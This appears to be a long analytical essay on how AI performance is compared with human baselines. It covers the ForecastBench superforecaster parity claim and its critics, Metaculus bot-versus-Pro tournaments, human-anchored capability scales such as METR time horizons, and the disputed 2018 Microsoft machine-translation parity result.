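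Most people outside the institute expected parity to take longer. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that, in a survey of the institute's expert panel published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

The Forecasting Research Institute announced likely parity on 16 July 2026, four months ahead of its January projection and eight months ahead of its March one. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists several systems whose accuracy is "statistically indistinguishable" from the superforecasters'. The best came from Cassi, a company whose software breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models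 and uses another model to produce the final number. For each system, the institute tested the hypothesis that it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's.

Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, and was the first system the institute had named as doing so. On a preliminary ranking, which covers only dataset questions, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that four Google DeepMind models were above them on that ranking in March, but three had dropped back by mid-April as more questions resolved.

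### Indistinguishable and equal

A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi's system were as accurate as the superforecasters, it would fall at least this far behind them by chance 41% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 41% chance they are equal. Google DeepMind's system would show a deficit at least as large as the one observed about one time in seven if it were equally accurate. None of these results would be surprising if the systems were as accurate as superforecasters, or if they were slightly worse.

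The projections and the July announcement also date different events. The projections were for the day when the two scores are the same. A system becomes statistically indistinguishable earlier than that, as soon as the remaining gap is too small for the test to detect. With the usual 5% threshold and a standard error of s on the gap, this happens when the gap falls below about 1.645s, so it comes

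1.645s / r

years before the projected crossing. If s were 0.01, a made-up but not unreasonable figure, the head start would be about a year. It also grows as the data get worse. A benchmark with a quarter as many questions has roughly twice the standard error, so it would announce parity another year sooner.

To support a claim of equality, a researcher can instead decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, say 0.005, and check whether the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within 0.005 of zero. Collecting fewer questions makes that test harder to pass. The July report doesn't include such a test, but the institute says that many of the intervals overlap substantially and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. "Likely parity" is a reasonable reading of the p-values together with two years of steady improvement, but the p-values alone would not justify it.

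Another difficulty is that the institute tests many systems and people naturally look at the best. One superforecaster in the institute's survey had predicted that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". Such luck doesn't explain why several teams using different methods reached about the same level, but it may well make the top system look better than it is.

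### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment published *Not So Fast* eight days after the announcement. It sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in whether AI has matched them, but its objections are specific enough to check.

Good Judgment complains most about the frozen baseline: the AI systems keep improving, while the human score dates from July 2024. A fixed human standard can be reasonable. Kapor and Kurzweil deliberately kept AI-assisted people out of their Turing test bet, and "as good as superforecasters were in 2024" is a clear target. The comparison is weaker where it relies on a chain of adjustments to connect 2024's questions with 2026's, which the institute agrees gets less reliable with time. On market questions, forecasters are compared by how far they beat the market price, which assumes that markets were as hard to beat in 2024 as they are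 now. Prediction markets have since become a multi-billion-dollar industry in which AI systems trade. If prices are more accurate as a result, the frozen baseline puts the AI systems at an unfair disadvantage, whereas Good Judgment suggests it favours them.

The snapshot is also small. By August 2026, only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved, and these make up half of their overall score. Suppose that on one of them the superforecasters' forecast was 90% and the market's was 50%. The outcome of that one question would then change their adjusted score on it by 0.8, their overall score by 0.007 and the projected crossing date by about five months.

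Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked as individuals, although research has found that teams do better. The objection is only partly right, because there was a group stage in the second half of the nine days. But Good Judgment's own projects typically put at least 16 superforecasters on a question, twice ForecastBench's average, and let them update their forecasts as news comes in. In 2025 a reader had told the Forecasting Research Institute that the comparison was instead unfair to the models, because it set a single model against the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than the crowd's members. ForecastBench's human baseline is somewhere in between, the median answer of about eight people who had some chance to talk. The leading AI entries are no longer single forecasts either; xAI, for example, averaged eight of Grok's answers to each question.

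Good Judgment argues that ForecastBench's questions aren't the sort that decision-makers pay for. Dataset questions suit a machine that can look up long statistical records, and developers have had two years to study the templates. The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like judgement, but some of those are also easy to answer from records, such as "Will Messi score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup?" Superforecasters might still be ahead on more unusual questions with sparser records. Nobody has run that comparison on a large scale, so the objection limits what parity on ForecastBench means but doesn't show that people are better on other questions.

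The last objection is that AI systems may be copying the market. ForecastBench includes the current market price in the question. In 2025 Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Cassi's system compares its answer with the price and reconsiders if the two are far apart. In January that step improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01, equivalent to about seven months of AI progress.

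*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how well a system could score on the Brier Index by only copying market prices. Submitting the displayed price every time would score 70.9 on market questions, and looking up the latest price on the day of the deadline would score 72.3. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, so copying doesn't account for the AI's result, though it does account for much of the performance lower in the table. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, but Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to doing so. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right".

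Dominus found another problem with writing forecasting questions about ForecastBench. The superforecasters' published score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts, because the index also depends on how hard the current pool of questions is. A question about when an AI system would reach 80.3, the human level in April, would have set a target that the superforecasters themselves no longer met by August.

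Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, in which an AI system did no better than the market. It says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025 they were certain of a cut, while the market's probability was in the low 90s. But the Federal Reserve makes only about eight of these decisions a year, and the AI system was tested on meetings that had already taken place. *AI forecasting in 2026*, an overview of Metaculus' research, advises against basing claims of parity on tests that use past events, because information about the outcome often leaks in.

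If Good Judgment is right that the human baseline is too weak, e/r shows roughly how much that matters. To move parity from July 2026 to July 2028, a proper team of superforecasters would have to score 0.049 instead of 0.081, a reduction of two fifths in the measured error. Better teamwork and updating might achieve part of that reduction, and on the trend so far, a smaller correction would delay parity by months.

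The institute had listed several of these weaknesses in its July report and promised a new superforecaster round, new dataset questions and questions that ask for a range of outcomes, all for autumn 2026. Good Judgment replied that another round like the last one would "merely reset the clock". It would prefer a continuing competition in which people and AI systems update their forecasts on questions from real decision-makers. As of early December 2026, the institute had not published results from the new round, so the 2024 forecasts were still the baseline.

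### FutureEval's fresh baseline

Metaculus collects new human forecasts each time it compares people with machines. In its FutureEval tournaments, developers enter forecasting bots, and a team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") answers some of the same questions over the same weeks. The bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. In spring 2026, the tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, 99 of which the Pros also answered. Metaculus picked the ten best bots using only the other questions, so that luck on the 99 couldn't get a bot onto the team, and then compared the two teams' combined forecasts.

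The table gives the bot team's average score per question against the Pros. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The figures up to spring 2026 come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, and the summer figure comes from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
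| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | |

The crossing-date formula would have given no date if applied to the first four seasons, because a straight line through those results has the bots falling further behind. Two seasons later, the teams were almost level. Fresh baselines avoid the long chain of adjustments, but each season has only about a hundred shared questions, so the results vary a lot. The questions also cover only events that resolve within a few months.

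Metaculus describes the spring result more cautiously than the Forecasting Research Institute described a similar one. The Pros' lead was not significant (one-sided p = 0.247), but Metaculus adds that this "should not be confused with a tie", because there isn't enough data to conclude that the true difference is zero. The interval extends to a Pro lead of nearly five points, about a quarter of their mid-2025 lead. The Pros' lead was even smaller in summer than in spring (two-sided p = 0.935).

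In the individual rankings, by contrast, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot in the spring, and Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten in the summer. Combining forecasts evidently helps bots more than Pros, perhaps because bots' mistakes differ more from one another. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while groups of two to ten bots scored around −2.

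Even the individual result depends on the ranking method. Metaculus ranks by total points, which penalises a bot for every question it doesn't answer. The bot Preseen-Chestnut answered only 71 of the 99 spring questions, but ranking by average score per question would have put it fifth, ahead of six Pros. It may have been lucky in which questions it missed.

Which bots represent AI matters as much as which people represent humans. In the summer, the combined forecast of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so AI was either level with the Pros or far behind them, depending on whether the weaker bots counted. A question on whether AI had matched professional forecasters by the end of that season would resolve "yes" if the criterion was no significant difference between the best teams, but "no" if the bot team had to score at least zero or a bot had to finish first.

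FutureEval's human standard can also rise over time. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) notes that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. The Pros of 2026 may therefore be better than those of 2024 partly because they use the kind of systems they are compared with. A frozen baseline from 2024 mostly omits this improvement, but a buyer choosing between a bot and a person today would want it included.

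### Alexander's broader judgement

Two weeks before the institute's announcement, Scott Alexander, who graded the 2016 survey, declared the question of parity more or less settled in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. He cited several pieces of evidence rather than a single benchmark. A founder's AI had reportedly turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, and a firm claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. In the spring Metaculus Cup, an open tournament of about fifty questions, people came first and second and a bot from the company Preseen came third.

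These signs of parity are weaker than they appear. A bot can bet on hundreds of markets a week, so it can make a fortune through speed and volume without being more accurate than a good human forecaster on any one question, as Alexander acknowledges. Founders whose bots lost money are also less likely to talk about it. The post's conclusion is milder than its title. Alexander thought the best people and the best bots were too close to tell apart, with bots perhaps very slightly ahead in finance and people very slightly ahead in everything else. Alexander estimated from Metaculus data that full parity was about six months away.

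De Neufville, who works with Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but reversed that view in August 2026. By then, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, including first. De Neufville still called such tournaments "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests.

In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top human performance, citing the institute's July report and the Metaculus Cup. The claim covers only "traditional" questions, which ask whether an event will happen. Experts at the institute told Alexander that AI was probably still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash. Parity can also be a low bar. That summer, leading human and AI forecasters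 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, but an AI system solved one in September.

A general judgement like Alexander's can draw on betting profits, tournaments and conversations with forecasters, none of which ForecastBench measures. It has no stated weights for these sources, so someone else could reasonably have used the same evidence to date the arrival of AI superforecasters six months earlier or later.

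Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Alexander quotes, predict that AI will never "meaningfully outperform" trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events, because so much of the remaining error is pure chance. A near-tie would be harder to count as meeting that standard. If they are right, AI scores will level off close to the human baseline. The yearly improvement r would then shrink towards zero near the point where the scores meet, and e/r would become very large. An error of 0.01 in the superforecasters' score, which shifts the date of parity by about seven months on the 2025 trend, could then decide whether AI ever passes them.

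## Placing AI systems on scales of human ability

Every benchmark with a human score needs its own group of people, and its human baseline stops being useful when the test saturates. Several researchers have tried to avoid these problems by placing people, AI systems and test questions on a common scale. A forecaster could then choose a point on the scale as a target that would outlast any single test. Such a scale works only if roughly the same questions are hard for people and AI systems.

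### The share of the world that could solve a question

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, measure difficulty by how rare success is. If a fraction p of the world's population would answer a question correctly, its level is

L = −log_B(p),

where B is the base of the logarithm. With B = 10, success becomes ten times rarer with each step up the scale.

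| Share of people who would succeed | Level | Number of people, out of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3 | 4 billion |
| 10% | 1 | 800 million |
| 1% | 2 | 80 million |
| 0.1% | 3 | 8 million |
| 0.001% | 5 | 80,000 |

If people who solve hard questions can also solve the easier ones, the median person reaches level 0.3 and someone at the 99th percentile reaches level 2. Forecasters who disagree about whether "human-level" means typical or exceptional human performance could then still agree on a system's level.

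Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues use language models to estimate p. They start from questions that large groups have already answered, mostly in school and reasoning tests. In one question from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, pupils had to work out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps, and 19% got it right. A language model is given a description of the pupils, the question and the 19%, and estimates what percentage of everyone alive would succeed under similar exam conditions. The estimate has to allow for age, health, access to education and what people forget after leaving school. The question is at level 0.72 for the pupils, and an estimate of 8% would put it at level 1.10 for the world.

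To check the method, Romero and colleagues gave five language models the success rate of a subgroup, such as one age group or one country, and asked for the rate in the whole sample, which the researchers already knew. On ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests, the models' average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 points for assuming that the whole sample did as well as the subgroup. The error on PISA was 9 to 11 points. On TIMSS, a mathematics and science test for younger pupils, it was 12 to 16 points. Assuming no difference there gives an error of about 13 points, so three of the five models seem to have done worse than no adjustment.

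The TIMSS errors also vary by country. The models' difficulty rankings correlated moderately with actual difficulty (about 0.59) in a group of countries that includes the United States, England and Australia, but hardly at all (about 0.02) in a group that includes Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. This is a serious weakness in a method for estimating how the whole world would do, since most people live outside the English-speaking countries.

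An error of a few percentage points also changes the level much more at the top of the scale. If half the world can solve a question and the model estimates 46%, the level rises from 0.30 to 0.34. If 1% can solve it and the model estimates 5%, the level drops from 2 to 1.3. The models' errors may well be smaller on very hard questions, but the levels that matter most for comparing AI with exceptional people are the least tested, because school tests contain few questions that only one person in a thousand could answer.

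Romero and colleagues use separate scales for different abilities. An existing set of rubrics, ADeLe, rates each question on 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences. The rubrics were built on the assumption that success becomes ten times rarer with each level, whatever the ability. Romero and colleagues instead estimate that it becomes about 5.1 times rarer with each level for knowledge, 1.7 times for quantitative reasoning and 1.6 times for comprehension. On the fitted lines, success at level 4 is about 50 times rarer for knowledge than for quantitative reasoning, so an AI system rated at level 4 in both would be far more unusual, by human standards, in its knowledge than in its quantitative reasoning. After making the scales comparable, they conclude that current AI systems rank higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities.

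Separate scales partly solve the problem that different things are hard for AI and for people, because a system can be ahead of nearly everyone on one scale and ordinary on another. Within each scale, though, questions that are harder for people still have to be harder for AI. Romero and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI systems made more errors on questions that people rated as harder. The rubrics also don't always match how hard questions are for people. Among questions about other people's beliefs and intentions, those with higher rubric ratings came out as easier for people, probably because there were too few questions at the upper levels.

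The choice of population also remains open. The world population includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, and Romero and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the human level easier for AI to reach than a sample of healthy, educated people would. Burnell and colleagues want a stricter baseline of adults with secondary education. If these adults solve a question three times as often as the world population does, its level is lower for them by log₁₀ 3, or about half a level. The difference is presumably larger for algebra than for everyday knowledge, so changing the population can change the order of the questions as well as their levels.

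### Human groups on the Epoch scale

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number for each AI system. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that model m's score on benchmark b is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b))),

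where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Ho and colleagues fitted all these numbers at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most models had taken only some of the tests, but the overlaps make it possible to compare models that took different ones. If GPT-4 took both an easy test and a harder one, its two scores help to show how much harder the second is, which helps in comparing a model that took only the easy test with one that took only the harder test. The capability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 a year, a little over half the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

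The capability numbers mean little to most readers. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* tries to fix this by treating groups of people as extra models. It takes their scores from published studies, fits them to the same curves, and extrapolates the trend in the leading AI systems to estimate when AI will reach each group's level.

| Group | Main human scores behind it | Capability | Crossing date |
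|---|---|---|---|
| Average people | Crowdworkers: 34.5% on MMLU, 88.4% on ScienceQA | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalists | People with or studying for doctorates in other fields: 21.9% on GPQA Diamond; one computer science doctoral student: 40% on the hardest MATH questions | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain experts | Specialists: 69.7% and 81.2% on GPQA Diamond; an estimated 89.8% on MMLU | 2.54 | May 2025 |
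| Top performers | A three-time mathematics olympiad gold medallist: 90% on the hardest MATH questions; a top player: 90% on GeoBench | 4.53 | October 2027 |

Even with the same tests and AI systems, "AI reaches human performance on technical benchmarks" could therefore mean any date from the end of 2022 to the autumn of 2027, depending on the human group used for comparison. The dates imply that AI gains about 0.8 points of capability a year on this version of the scale, so placing a human group one point higher delays the date when AI matches it by about 15 months. The lab gives a 95% interval of May 2027 to March 2028 for top performers, but the interval does not account for uncertainty about how good those performers are.

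That uncertainty must be large, because two people's scores on two tests largely determine the level. Ho and colleagues list one of those tests, GeoBench, among the ones that fit the single scale badly. Google's Gemini models do better on it than their overall capability predicts, and several Claude models do worse. Data on the other groups are limited too. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions with four answer choices, the generalists scored 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The formula doesn't adjust for guessing, so on this test alone it would rank someone who answered at random above a person with a doctorate in another field. The two specialist scores on the same test differ by more than 11 percentage points. If α were 2 for that test, a plausible but made-up value, the difference would equal 0.3 points of capability, or about five months of progress.

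The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab also put committees of experts on the scale, at 2.97. One of the scores behind this figure comes from FrontierMath, where about 40 strong mathematics students and specialists, working in teams, collectively solved 35% of the questions in four and a half hours. Another is the 79.6% rate at which finance experts agreed with one another, which measures their consistency more than their ability.

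Before fitting the main version, the lab removed eight of the 38 benchmarks, including HellaSwag and the first ARC test, because people find them easy and AI systems have found them hard. With these included, average people came out as more capable than domain experts. This happened because crowdworkers had mostly taken common-sense tests, on which they did well and AI did badly, while the experts had mostly taken hard science tests. Missing data explains much of the odd ranking. When the lab assumed that generalists and experts would score 100% on any test where average people scored above 90%, most of the expert groups moved back above average people, though average people still ranked too high.

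But more data on people would not make common-sense questions hard for people or easy for early AI systems. The lab made a single scale workable by keeping only tests whose difficulty for people roughly matches their difficulty for AI, which also limits what the dates cover. AI passed average people in December 2022 on technical and scientific tests, but that date doesn't apply to the common-sense questions the lab removed.

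A single number can also hide differences between AI systems. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee gives Astra an overall score of 166 on Epoch's rescaled index and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On the software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164. A question about which system first reaches a given level could resolve differently depending on whether it uses the whole index or only the part the asker cares about.

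One reader objected in a comment on the lab's post that its claims can't be true in the ordinary sense, because average people, generalists and experts are all still employable. The post already included a warning that expert-level scores do "not mean models can replace domain experts in their actual work". Benchmarks leave out ambiguity, social context and long projects in which people revise their work as they go. The authors replied that real experts had nonetheless taken these tests and done worse than the leading models.

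Both points can be right, because the objection is to the names of the groups. "Specialists' accuracy on short science questions" would have provoked less argument than "domain experts". Later evidence supports the reader's objection to what the names suggest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its index. This was about 18 months after AI passes domain experts on the lab's trend.

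### How long a task takes a person

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures the length of tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task that the system has a 50% chance of completing. A two-hour horizon refers to the person's time, not the system's, and AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

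METR fits a curve for each AI system,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, α reflects the system's ability and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. At p = 80% the left side is 1.39, and the horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β). If β is 0.6, for example, this factor is about five, so a system that completes 16-hour tasks half the time would complete tasks of only about three hours four times out of five.

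These percentages are averages over tasks. GPT-5 has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running the system several times therefore may not get a particular two-hour task done.

The people METR timed are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' relevant experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They get the same instructions as the AI systems and know little about the project beforehand, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. An employee who already knew the code would often be quicker.

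About four people try each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had too few valid times for 29% of the tasks and used a value from an expert instead. Leaving out failed attempts probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the timed people were all unrepresentatively fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ from one another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

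An error in the human times therefore has a limited effect on forecasts. If the horizon doubles every d months and the human times are wrong by a factor of k, the crossing date moves by

d log₂ k

months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date by a little over four months. The calculation assumes that the error is the same for short and long tasks. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not check, the doubling time itself could be wrong.

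In 2026 METR ran short of long tasks. In January METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of the 228 took people eight hours or more. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range that corresponds to more than a year of progress. In March METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent systems' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

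METR then added longer tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest horizon had been about an hour. On most of METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

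A time horizon has no point at which AI equals people, so a forecaster has to pick a task length and a success rate. If the trend continued from 27 hours, the 50% horizon would reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, around September 2027. Requiring 80% success instead would add about eight months if β is 0.6. Forecasters, including members of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, have predicted the time horizon. A forecasting question that gave only the length in hours, without a success rate, would leave out much of what determines the date.

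A scale based on human time also depends on how well that time predicts difficulty for AI, which varies along the scale. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks, allowing the relationship between human time and difficulty to be curved. Between two and 30 minutes the curve is nearly flat, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes three. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes the relationship is close to a straight line, but nobody knows whether that continues for tasks much longer than a day. If the curve flattened there, horizons would rise sharply without much improvement in the systems, while a steeper curve would make progress seem to stall.

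Outside software, the time a task takes people can be a much poorer guide to whether AI will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian point to METR's own work on questions about videos, where human time had little to do with AI success, and to a study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues that found a similarly weak link across a broad range of paid tasks. Where the link is that weak, a time horizon doesn't describe what a system can do. Even on software, Nguyen and Fithian found that a general ability score with no human unit follows METR's published horizons almost exactly, and Ho and colleagues' capability score also predicts them well. The trend in horizons is probably real, but much of it may be a trend in AI ability to which METR has attached hours, and the comparison with people depends on those hours.

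The November tests included some work that a program can't mark, and AI did worse on it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The tasks that produce the 27-hour figure all have checkable answers, and developers can train models most easily on tasks of that kind.

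*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) tries to measure how much this matters inside AI companies. Naam compares 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data with estimates from OpenAI's and Google's own research work, and finds the extrapolated ones 33 and 41 times as long. At METR's doubling time, horizons take about a year and a half to grow by a factor of 33. The ratios are rough because Naam inferred the METR horizons from scores on Epoch's index and the companies measured success in their own ways. Naam also finds that the gap at OpenAI grew between June and October 2026. If the gap keeps growing, a forecaster who uses METR's trend to predict when research will be automated would give a date more than a year and a half too early, and adding a fixed delay would not correct the error.

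## Translation and paid work judged by human evaluators

METR's longest time horizons come from tasks with answers that a program can check. Most sentences have many good translations, so researchers ask people to judge a translation instead. These evaluators rate each text or choose the better of two, whereas the judges in a Turing test guess which text a person wrote. In 2018 Microsoft announced, based on such judgements, that machine translation had caught up with professional translators. Other researchers then changed who judged the same translations and what the evaluators saw, and got the opposite result.

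### Microsoft's claim of parity

In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) evaluate a Microsoft system. They first define parity intuitively, saying that a machine has reached it if a bilingual person judges its translation to be equivalent to a human one. For the experiment they replace this with a statistical definition, under which parity means no significant difference between the scores that evaluators give to the machine and human translations.

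The texts came from a 2017 contest at WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation. Fifteen bilingual crowdworkers saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time, and moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. Hassan and colleagues mixed in deliberately damaged translations to catch workers who weren't paying attention. Some people give higher marks than others, so the researchers also converted each score x to

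z = (x − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that evaluator's scores. They collected at least 1,827 ratings for each set of translations.

| Translation | Average score | Average z |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's best system | 69.0 | 0.237 |
| Professional translation from scratch | 68.5 | 0.220 |
| Google Translate's output, corrected by people | 67.3 | 0.141 |
| Best system in the 2017 contest | 62.3 | −0.094 |
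| The contest's official human translation | 62.1 | −0.115 |

A rank-sum test, which checks whether one set of ratings tends to be higher than another, showed no significant difference between Microsoft's system and the professional translation. The result depended heavily on which human translation was used for comparison. Microsoft's system was significantly better than the contest's official translation, which the 2017 winner had already matched.

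The table combines three rounds in which almost the same workers rated the same sentences. Hassan and colleagues ran three more rounds on other sentences. The professional translation scored higher than the machine's in all three, though never by a statistically significant margin, and it scored higher in five of the six rounds overall. As with ForecastBench, a test may find no difference because it has too little data. Hassan and colleagues did not claim that the machine's translations were free of errors, or that the result would hold for other languages and kinds of text.

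### What reversed the verdict

WMT had taken about half of the 2,001 Chinese sentences from English news and paid people to translate them, so Microsoft's system was turning them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, and in this test set the original Chinese had a vocabulary about 13% more varied. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, reanalysed Microsoft's own ratings for each half separately. Counting only the Chinese originals reversed the verdict, with the professional translation significantly better than the machine's. On the other half, the machine was slightly ahead.

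Toral and colleagues also ran their own comparison, in which two professional translators and three bilingual researchers in language technology ranked the Microsoft, Google and professional translations of each sentence. The evaluators could see the sentences before and after it in Chinese. For sentences originally written in Chinese, the two professionals clearly preferred the human translation. The researchers also scored it higher, but the gap was about a third as large and wasn't statistically significant.

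The professionals also agreed with each other more. Toral and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)),

where P(A) is how often two evaluators agree and P(E) is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.254 for the professionals and 0.130 for the researchers. Both figures are low. Even the professionals achieved only a quarter of the possible agreement beyond chance.

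Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested the effect of context more directly. They used only texts originally written in Chinese and had professional translators with at least three years' experience choose between Microsoft's translation and the human one, sometimes for isolated sentences and sometimes for whole articles. Asked which isolated sentence conveyed the meaning better, the translators chose the machine's 49.5% of the time and the human's 41.4%, and called the rest ties. For whole articles, they chose the machine's 37.0% of the time and the human's 52.0%.

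Excluding ties, the human translation won 86 of 189 sentence comparisons (46%) and 104 of 178 article comparisons (58%). Only the article result differs significantly from the even split expected if the two translations were equally good (p < 0.05). The difference between the two percentages is also unlikely to be due to chance. It is about 2.5 standard errors if the ratings are independent, which is only roughly true because so few people supplied them.

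Context helps evaluators notice translation errors. In an article about a festival in Hong Kong, Microsoft's system called the event the "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "2016 Python Cultural Festival" in the next. Anyone who reads both sentences can see that something is wrong, but an evaluator who sees only the second has little reason to suspect an error, particularly without the Chinese source text.

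| Ratings | Texts | Evaluators | What they saw | More accurate or preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassan and colleagues | Half translated from English | Crowdworkers | Single sentences | No significant difference |
| The same, reanalysed by Toral and colleagues | Chinese originals | Crowdworkers | Single sentences | Human |
| Toral and colleagues | Chinese originals | Researchers | Sentences in order | No significant difference |
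| Toral and colleagues | Chinese originals | Professionals | Sentences in order | Human |
| Läubli and colleagues | Chinese originals | Professionals | Single sentences | No significant difference |
| Läubli and colleagues | Chinese originals | Professionals | Whole articles | Human |

Each of the three changes therefore reversed the verdict in at least one comparison. The evidence on context is the cleanest, since the texts, the translations and the kind of evaluator stayed the same. The evidence on expertise is thinner, since it comes from comparing two people with three others. Expertise also wasn't enough by itself, because Läubli's professionals could not tell the translations apart in accuracy until they saw whole articles. A professional's advantage may lie largely in noticing things that an isolated sentence doesn't contain.

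The choice of human translator also mattered. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, bought a second professional translation from a company that had a native speaker check the English. On whole articles, evaluators found this version much more fluent than the machine's but not significantly more accurate. The check had apparently removed some content. In a sample of 150 sentences, this version left out part of the meaning in 62, the machine's in 34, and the translation that Microsoft had ordered in 22.

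One of the researchers, who didn't know which translation was which, looked for errors of every kind in the same 150 sentences. The machine translation had at least one error in 118 of them, the second human translation in 103 and Microsoft's human translation in 81. Even the better human translation therefore had errors in more than half of its sentences. Error counts also depend heavily on who counts. Microsoft had found incorrect words in under 8% of sentences from the same system, while this researcher found them in 57%.

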